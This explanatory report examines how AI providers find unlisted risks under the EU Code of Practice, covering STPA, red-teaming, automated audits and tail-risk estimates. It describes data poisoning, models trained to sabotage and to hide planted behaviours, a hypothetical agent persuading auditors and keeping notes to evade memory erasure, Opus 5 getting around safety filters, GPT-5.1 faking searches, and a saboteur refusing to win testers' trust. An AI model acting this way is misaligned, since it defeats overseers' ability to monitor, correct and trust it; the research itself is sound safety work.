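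AI companies often call structured risk analysis "threat modelling". The term can confuse people from cybersecurity, who use it for analysing threats to a system, because in AI it sometimes means analysing threats the system poses to others.

Meta, which has not signed the Code, starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios for each and identifies the capabilities an attacker would need, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company also promises periodic exercises to anticipate new catastrophic risks, and an additional one before it develops a model that may go well beyond the current frontier. The evaluators scored its risk modelling at 41%, although they found that Meta had clearly modelled every risk area it had identified.

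Workshops are cheap and can produce surprising ideas, but their results don't show what the group failed to discuss. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described their search for hazards. He found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. He used documents published in 2024 and early 2025, so his finding may not describe what these companies do in late 2026.

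### Reviewing the training data

Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's text includes reviews of training data among the methods a provider can use, for example to look for data poisoning or tampering. In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. A poisoned coding model might write secure code for everyone except one named company. Testers would miss this unless they happened to mention that company, so reviewing the data may be more likely to reveal the problem than testing the finished model.

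A review can also suggest what to test. If the data contains thousands of detailed laboratory protocols, the model may be better at practical biology than its developers expected. If it contains many conversations in which an assistant flatters the user, the model may learn to do the same. The Code reflects this link between data and propensities in its examples of safety measures, which include filtering out data that could teach a model to give misleading accounts of its own reasoning.

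Nobody can read the trillions of words used to train a large model, so staff rely on samples, keyword searches, automatic classifiers and records of where the data came from. Most of these work only if the reviewer already knows what to look for. Finding nothing dangerous in the data is also weak evidence that the model is safe, because a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous plan. A developer that builds on another company's model may not have the original data.

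This method appears under the heading "model-independent information", which is odd because a training set usually belongs to a particular model or family of models. A provider that took the heading literally might look only at public datasets and overlook its own.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Fault trees work well when something breaks, but accidents in complex software often happen even though every part works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses such accidents. It is based on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which someone or something has to keep a process within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

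The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the *losses* that people want to avoid and the *hazards* that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. They draw the *control structure*. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. The drawing shows the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
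3. They examine each command and ask how it could become an *unsafe control action*. They consider four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. They write *loss scenarios* that explain why each unsafe action might occur.

AI risk modelling often defines a hazard as a capability or tendency of the model itself. STPA's definition also covers the model's surroundings, so the method can reveal risks that a list of model capabilities would not suggest.

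#### A coding agent as an example

Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent release updates to its live software. The agent is the controller, and the control action is "release the update". An automatic test program gives the agent feedback by reporting any tests that fail.

| Question about the release | Unsafe condition | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't act? | An urgent security fix is waiting | Attackers exploit a known flaw |
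| What if it acts when it shouldn't? | The update contains a serious fault | The service fails |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The tests have not run yet | An undetected fault reaches customers |
| What if it stops too soon? | Only half the servers have the update | Incompatible versions corrupt customer records |

The analysts then ask why the agent might release an update before the tests have run. One possible reason is that the test program crashes on starting and returns an empty report. The agent finds no failures listed and releases the update. The report is accurate but incomplete, and the agent has followed its instructions, but its designers gave it no way to tell whether the tests had passed or never run.

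In one company, this is an ordinary software fault. But thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If a popular test program changed its report format, many agents could release faulty updates on the same day, including to software that hospitals or electricity suppliers use. The model's provider can now list damage to critical infrastructure from automated software maintenance as a candidate risk, one that involves no attacker and no deception by the model.

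It is unclear whether the risk passes the Code's filter. Companies would be unlikely to let a weak model release software unsupervised, which suggests that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. However, a strict assessor could object that weaker models would make this mistake more often.

#### Trials on AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that carries out research inside an AI company and might try to send secret code to outsiders. He started from an existing outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. He listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard through the remaining stages. He worked out four of the resulting unsafe actions in detail:

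- Security staff notice that the agent is leaking code but delay shutting it down, because managers want an important project finished.
- A command to erase the agent's memory between tasks fails because of a software fault, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The agent persuades a human auditor to approve a suspicious piece of work.
- The agent stores notes to itself in files it has permission to edit, so that it can continue a plan after its memory has been erased.

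These scenarios combine technical and human causes. For instance, the agent can persuade the auditor only if the two can communicate and the auditor is persuadable. A capability test would examine the agent's persuasiveness but might not reveal that the company had let it communicate with the auditor.

There is little evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. The original safety case was only a sketch, so it is unsurprising that a longer analysis added to it. No second team studied the same system in an ordinary workshop for comparison, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. He recommends that companies make this comparison in a pilot, in which one or two people analyse a single threat and record the cost and any scenarios that existing methods had missed.

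All six losses in his example also fall on the AI company: stolen intellectual property, lower productivity, damaged reputation, financial loss, legal trouble and disrupted operations. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, such as harm to national security, and under the AI Act including them would be essential. A provider that starts from its own losses may carry out all four stages correctly and still miss a threat to public health or fundamental rights.

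Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start with the people involved, including those who never use the product. They identify what each group values and define a possible loss for each value. In their example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because the user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues. The analysis leads to a rule that the agent must not send people information about events they are not attending.

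The researchers then built a formal model of the agent and had a program search for sequences of steps that broke the rules. The program quickly found leaks when the agent was unrestricted and found none once the restrictions were in place. These results are preliminary because the researchers tested a model of an agent rather than an agent in use, and the program checked only sequences up to a fixed length.

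Doshi and colleagues deliberately studied an agent with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. STPA also needs a particular system to analyse, which is a difficulty for providers of general-purpose models because they don't know every system their customers will build. They can still analyse a few important ones, such as their own chatbot, a typical coding agent and the agents their researchers use. The Code's recitals support this, since they say that risk assessment should include the software around the model where the provider can reasonably foresee it.

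In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) extended the method to building and running an AI system, and found that it could detect potential sources of harm in both. They turned their approach into a guideline called PHASE, which accounts for problems particular to AI, such as opaque models and uncertain capabilities. According to Mylius, their case studies covered narrow systems, so they provide less evidence about frontier models.

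#### Cost and automation

STPA has a reputation for being slow. In response, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned reliability rather than AI risk, and an estimate made after the incidents may overstate the benefit. Five months is also a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months, although it could reuse much of the control structure from one model to the next.

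Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, since STPA divides it into small tasks that a person can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a paper from July 2026, presents an AI tool for hazard analysis and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include model calls that nobody logged, results attributed to the wrong version of a model, and a tampered system description that steered the whole analysis. If a provider used its own model to look for that model's risks, any blind spot in the model could also carry over into the list of risks.

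STPA is probably most useful for identifying risks once a provider has a rough list of them. Mylius mostly found new routes to a harm he had already named, and these belong in the scenarios under Measure 2.2. He argues that the consequences of a loss scenario can also point to a new area of risk, and the coding agent example above shows how that might happen. But STPA will miss a harm that nobody includes among the losses and that none of the scenarios leads to.

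### How companies decide which risks to track

Desk methods can identify more risks than a company wants to monitor, so the company has to choose among them. OpenAI has published the most explicit criteria for this choice of any company Mylius examined. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a plan for dealing with severe risks, makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI then tests for that capability whenever it releases a model covered by the framework.

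| OpenAI's criterion | Closest test in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | The risk "could stem from the model" | A candidate risk under the Code needs no worked-out path |
| *Measurable*: tests can closely track the capability behind the harm | None in the filter | Under the Code, a risk can count even if it is hard to measure |
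| *Severe*: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Significant impact on the Union market | The Code also covers fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| *Net new*: not possible with, for example, the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI | Specific to high-impact capabilities | OpenAI compares with a world without frontier AI. A strict reading of the Code compares with weaker models |
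| *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is felt at once or cannot be prevented from following | High velocity, difficult to reverse | OpenAI requires one of these. The Code treats them as contributing characteristics |
| None | Spreads at scale across the value chain | OpenAI has no equivalent |

OpenAI's filter is stricter than the Code on most points but looser on novelty. It compares risks with the tools of 2021, so a fraud that became possible with a 2023 model could count as "net new" but fail a strict reading of the Code's specificity test.

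The measurement criterion is the most troubling one for identifying new risks, because a company that tracks only what it can measure will tend to overlook the risks it understands least. OpenAI partly addresses this with "Research Categories", capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. In April 2025 they included acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for them. The Code has no similar category, which could help a provider keep track of a candidate risk it isn't ready to call systemic.

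OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude mental-health harm from heavy chatbot use, since that harm builds up slowly and is hard to measure. They cover concentration of power a little better, because OpenAI tracks the ability of AI to accelerate AI research, which is the capability behind that risk. But the danger OpenAI describes is that new capabilities could appear faster than people can oversee them. That description leaves out a small group successfully using the model to gain power, so the company could run the right tests and still not study the risk.

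#### The case of manipulation

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, which the company removed in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse.

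OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion was that it didn't fit the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion, but thought OpenAI was still responsible. The old framework's highest threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, and he argued that such a model would be dangerous however well society prepared. He thought persuasion could at least have become a Research Category.

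A year later, OpenAI (2026) included manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published it on 28 May to show how it meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework publicly summarises OpenAI's commitments under the Code and covers the Code's four specified risks, including harmful manipulation.

OpenAI had thus excluded manipulation under its own criteria and restored it, at least formally, because the Code's list is compulsory. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit the risk better than testing beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for this one. The public summary also contains no capability tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. The full version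 sent to the AI Office may contain more.

#### Risks beyond the four

OpenAI's public summary lists no fifth systemic risk. It refers to "structured processes" and a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice, but it doesn't describe the candidates the company considered or explain why it rejected them. Its definition of systemic risk includes the example of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the example still fits explosions and cyberattacks better than discrimination or gradual harm to mental health.

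By contrast, the research organisation METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, written for an imaginary developer, covers the four specified risks "as well as identifying any additional systemic" risks. OpenAI's word "currently" leaves room for additions, but readers can't see what would lead the company to add a risk. Some signatory may also have reported a fifth risk confidentially in its Model Report.

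The criteria may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and another, Astra, might already have reached the framework's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI was still judging Astra against the existing threshold on 18 August, in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

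By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases and safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. These reviews give staff more chances to revisit the list of risks. However, a safety case can only address hazards that someone has identified, so Mylius argues that it needs to be supported by a systematic hazard analysis.

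#### The comparison of July 2025

When the Code appeared, its supporters could point out that much of it described what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with safety frameworks, model documentation and other public material from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

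This was evidence of precedent, and the researchers did not present it as a test of compliance. A company's passage could count as relevant to risk identification even if it only mentioned an expert workshop, without saying who attended, what they discussed or what they concluded. The comparison also used a draft of the Code, which the final version replaced the same month.

Since then, voluntary promises have become commitments under a Code that the AI Office uses when supervising signatories, and at least one company, OpenAI, has written a framework specifically for the Code. But OpenAI's public description of how it looks for unlisted risks has not become much more detailed. Its 2026 summary repeats most of what its April 2025 framework said about its "holistic" assessment and adds the European Commission to the bodies it may consult.

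### Who does the work

The people who build a model know things that outsiders don't, such as which features the company plans to add and what the model did during training. They should take part in any search for risks, but there are several reasons not to leave it to them alone.

Builders think mainly about the uses they designed the model for. In Mylius's example of the hidden notes, the designers had assumed that the agent would use its files only for its work, and that assumption would have shaped their search for hazards. Builders may also lack relevant knowledge, since even an excellent software engineer can know very little about hospitals or elections. They share the company's commercial interest in keeping the list of risks short. Mylius's cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how common these problems are.

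Commitment 8 of the Code addresses this through the company's organisation. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret it, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report examines the wording, legal context and purpose of the commitment, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers priorities and a checklist. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it sees the greatest need for clarification. Under that measure, providers must allocate four responsibilities:

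- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks that come from the company's models. It suits the heads of research or product development, who control the work.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking how they manage the risks. It suits a chief risk officer who doesn't also run product development.
- **Risk oversight** means supervising the whole process, usually from the board or one of its committees.
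- **Risk assurance** means giving the board an independent view of whether the process is adequate, for example through internal auditors.

This division helps most with risks the company already knows about. An unlisted risk has no owner, and an auditor who checks whether staff followed the procedure may not ask what the procedure missed. A provider could close this gap by making someone outside product development responsible for finding new risks, with the authority to add a candidate risk even if the risk owners object.

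That person would also need resources, which under Measure 8.2 include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Access to information is easy to neglect, but a risk team that first hears about a new memory feature on the day of its release can't work out in time what risks it might create. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. Identifying risks depends heavily on whether junior employees can suggest embarrassing ones without damaging their careers.

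OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the threat models for Tracked Categories and can recommend changes to the framework. Under the April 2025 framework, the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. For the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for oversight. The public summary does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities.

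## Testing a model for risks nobody listed

Desk analysis can find only the risks that analysts imagine or work out. Testing can reveal others, because the model sometimes does something nobody anticipated.

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office for about a month to see whether it could make a profit. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Claude also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A test that measured only profit would not have recorded any of this behavior.

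The results of a trial like this depend a good deal on who takes part. Newer models with closer supervision did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

### Fixed tests and open-ended tests

In a fixed test, such as an exam on laboratory methods, the model answers set questions or attempts set tasks, and the testers score the results by a rule they chose beforehand. The score can be much higher than they expected, but the test measures only the ability they had in mind.

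In an open-ended test, the tester can follow up anything odd and has no complete list of possible outcomes. Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's text requires signatories to include this kind of testing, with a view to finding three things:

- **Unexpected behaviours**, such as the offer to deliver in person.
- **Capability boundaries**, the points at which the model stops coping. Claude could find suppliers for unusual drinks but failed to notice when customers were exploiting its prices.
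- **Emergent properties**, which the Code doesn't define. The term usually means abilities or patterns that appear without anyone having trained for them, for example when many copies of a model work together.

Like the Code's rules on gathering information and monitoring, the requirement formally covers only risks the provider has already identified. A provider could limit its open-ended tests to the four specified risks, and the Code sets no minimum amount of this testing. But if the tests turn up anything surprising, the provider has to take it into account when it next compiles its candidate risks.

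### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful. A virologist might ask for help with an experiment, notice that the model corrects a mistake only a specialist would catch, and drop the planned questions to find out what else it can help with. This freedom to change course makes red-teaming good at discovering unexpected risks. But it is limited by what the invited experts know, and a panel of virologists and hackers is unlikely to notice that a model encourages eating disorders.

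Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. They must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, which is ample for a fixed set of tests but rather short for an open-ended search for unlisted risks.

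Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or they search early and find nobody qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal emphasises domain expertise, which is sensible for the four specified risks, but it is less clear who counts as a domain expert on an unidentified risk.

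Red-teaming also can't show how common a failure is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so its results don't show how often ordinary prompts would cause them. The same is true of human red-teaming. If 50 of 1,000 hostile attempts succeed, it doesn't follow that 5% of users will see the failure.

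### One model auditing another

Developers increasingly use one model to test another, because people can hold only a limited number of test conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for this. Someone writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore, an auditing agent develops it into a long conversation with the model under test, and the tool scores the transcript. In its first run, on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, Petri elicited behaviours including deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

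Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company transferred the tool to an independent non-profit in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

#### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test how well such methods work by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor discovers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one in four copies of a Llama model, using different combinations of training methods, and trained all 56 copies not to admit to the planted behaviour.

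An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format.

Giving the investigator summaries of Petri transcripts lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed what it found. It detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, while its detections of a planted concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits partly to its standard seed instructions, many of which concern opportunities for sabotage. Like desk analysis, an automated audit therefore depends on somebody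 first thinking of the situations to test.

These success rates probably overstate how well the method finds unlisted risks. The investigator was told that every model was hiding something, and it had ten guesses, which is a lot. But the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

#### Finding the saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller exercise that also included harmless models. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They borrowed the format from a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions, and a researcher who audits models for real releases had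 two hours to identify the saboteurs.

He got all five right. The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the most blatant. For the other two, Petri had correctly flagged individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared in the averages and the summary because even the harmless versions often behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He found a score for "bizarre" behaviour particularly useful. This is encouraging for finding unlisted risks, because a behaviour can be strange without fitting any listed category.

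The exercise was easy in some respects, since nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide and the auditor knew he was looking for sabotage. He still missed one piece of evidence. When prompted to write in a voice other than the assistant's, one of the models completed a sentence about its next deployment with a plan to insert security holes.

### Replaying conversations and watching pilot use

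Seed instructions come from people who are looking for problems, but ordinary users do things that no tester would think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses ordinary users' conversations to test a model before release. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.

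Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They knew of one significant new kind of misalignment in that period, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit would have caught this before release. This is one success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

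However, the simulation underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. It predicted the behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the simulation had underestimated an unknown behaviour by the same factor, an auditor could easily have overlooked it.

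Replaying is hardest for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. When they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document that accompanies the model's release, includes a test of coding agents on replayed internal traffic.

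A company can also monitor how its own staff use a model before customers get it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had the best results so far on the company's automated audit. But monitoring of internal use found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

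This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 2,100 completions would contain 0.21 such cases on average, so it would most likely contain none. An audit doesn't sample at random, and a good seed instruction can make a rare behaviour much more likely. But a provider that relied on the audit scores would have had little reason to list "agents that break restrictions to get a job done" as a candidate risk.

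### Tests during training

If a provider waits until a model is finished to test it, staff may already be using the model, and changing it is expensive. Measure 1.2 therefore requires lighter tests at trigger points, which are meant to catch changes earlier. The provider must describe and justify its trigger points in its Framework. It can define them by compute, user access, time, stage of development or what the model can do in its current setting. For example, it might run a set of automated tests each time training compute doubles, and again before it connects the model to the company's code.

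These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so they take few enough resources to repeat. They help staff discover risks mainly by showing how a model has changed. If a model succeeds at a task it failed a month earlier, staff can ask what else it has learned. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final result.

A light test that finds nothing is weak evidence. Most such tests are automated and fixed, so they are more likely to detect a higher score than a new kind of behaviour. The Code requires the provider to broaden or deepen its assessment based on the results, but doesn't specify how large a change should trigger this.

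### Why weak elicitation hides risks

Any of these tests can miss an ability that the model has but doesn't display. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the full range of what a model can do or tends to do. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools and more computing time, and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum standards:

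1. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. If criminals could strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning, the testers must do so too.
2. They must match the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have. The provider has to consider products it plans and, unless it can rule out a similar use, products it knows to be built on similar models.

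The first standard is hard to apply to an unlisted risk because no scenario yet describes the attacker. The second is more useful. If customers will connect a model to their email but the provider tests it only in a chat window, the provider will miss whatever the model does with email.

The simplest mistake in elicitation is to ask each question only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a question one time and give a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. For each request, it compared a single answer, in which the model always picked the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

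| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The requests contained no tricks to get around the safeguards. A persistent user, or many ordinary users, would eventually get answers that a quick test suggests the model never gives.

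The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests by mistake if each were tried 10,000 times. The models are also much smaller than those covered by the systemic-risk duties. The general point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

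### What a clean result leaves open

A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 trials without the behaviour is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Three divided by the number of trials approximates this upper bound.

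For a product with 10 million comparable uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 occurrences daily.

| Trials without the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its rate | Occurrences still possible per day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds. The true number may be zero, and many of the occurrences might be harmless. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, and a thousand slight variations on one prompt amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. It also assumes that someone recognises the behaviour when it appears, which may not happen with a risk that isn't on the list.

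OpenAI's replayed conversations come closest to meeting these conditions, but they can still miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the model handles 10 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about once a day.

Few companies can run 30 million trials for every concern, so researchers try to make rare behaviour more frequent and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.002%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer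 samples than testing the original model directly, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Eshra and colleagues' method doesn't need this access. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeat. They then multiply the proportions that pass each stage to get the overall probability, so stages of 10%, 10% and 30% give 0.3%. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 trials, including for two frontier models. However, they studied answers that were far too long or repetitive, and their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that doesn't imitate real users. They say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in practice.

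### Extrapolating from the worst samples

Testers can also use the most worrying results of a small test to forecast harmful behaviour across a much larger number of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the probability, however small, that the model responds to each test prompt with the harmful behaviour. It then measures how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases, and extends the trend.

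Suppose the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 100,000 (10^−5). The size of the exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 4.17 and then 3.47. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 15,000, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 3,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities, with −log(−log *p*) rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

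The researchers tested this on older Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough forecast can give useful early warning that a failure is likely to appear at scale.

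Extrapolation can help a provider decide whether an odd behaviour found in open-ended testing belongs on its list of candidate risks. It can't reveal a kind of behaviour that the testers haven't defined, and it assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also warn that a small test may not capture the most extreme cases.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for one such failure. Suppose a small share of uses, *ε*, triggers a separate kind of behaviour, perhaps through a particular phrase. With *m* test cases and *N* real uses, the chance that this behaviour never appears in testing but does appear after release is about e^(−*mε*) × (1 − e^(−*Nε*)). For a share of one in a million, 1,000 tests and 10 million uses, the chance is 99.9%. The worst test results would then all come from the model's ordinary behaviour, so their trend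 would give no information about the hidden behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful if it can distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Much of this was easy because exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" are obvious clues.

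What the model does without being asked is more worrying. In tests of alignment, its reasoning referred to the oversight process in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The model explicitly identified the situation as an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the set of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. These figures come from the model's written reasoning, so they would not include any recognition that it didn't write down.

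One transcript from the sabotage exercise shows how a model that recognises a test could mislead the tester. The model, which researchers had trained to sabotage, received an unauthorised request to release another model. It reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing might build trust and leave it freer to sabotage later. It refused, and a tester who read only the answer would have been reassured. The transcript doesn't show that ordinary models, without that training, reason this way.

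A test that finds no harmful behaviour is weaker evidence that the model is safe if the model may be deceiving its testers, though any harmful behaviour still shows what the model is capable of. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to minimise the risk of deception during tests, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Developers have responded mainly by making tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the simulated situations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. OpenAI goes further by replaying conversations with real prompts. On all three of OpenAI's measures, signs that a model thought it was being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use.

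Anthropic also examines Opus 5's internal activity when it judges how far to trust its alignment assessment of the model. *AuditBench* gives some reason for caution about relying on such methods. Tools that read or altered the internals of its test models helped the investigator with some of the planted behaviours, but did worse overall than the best text-only tools.

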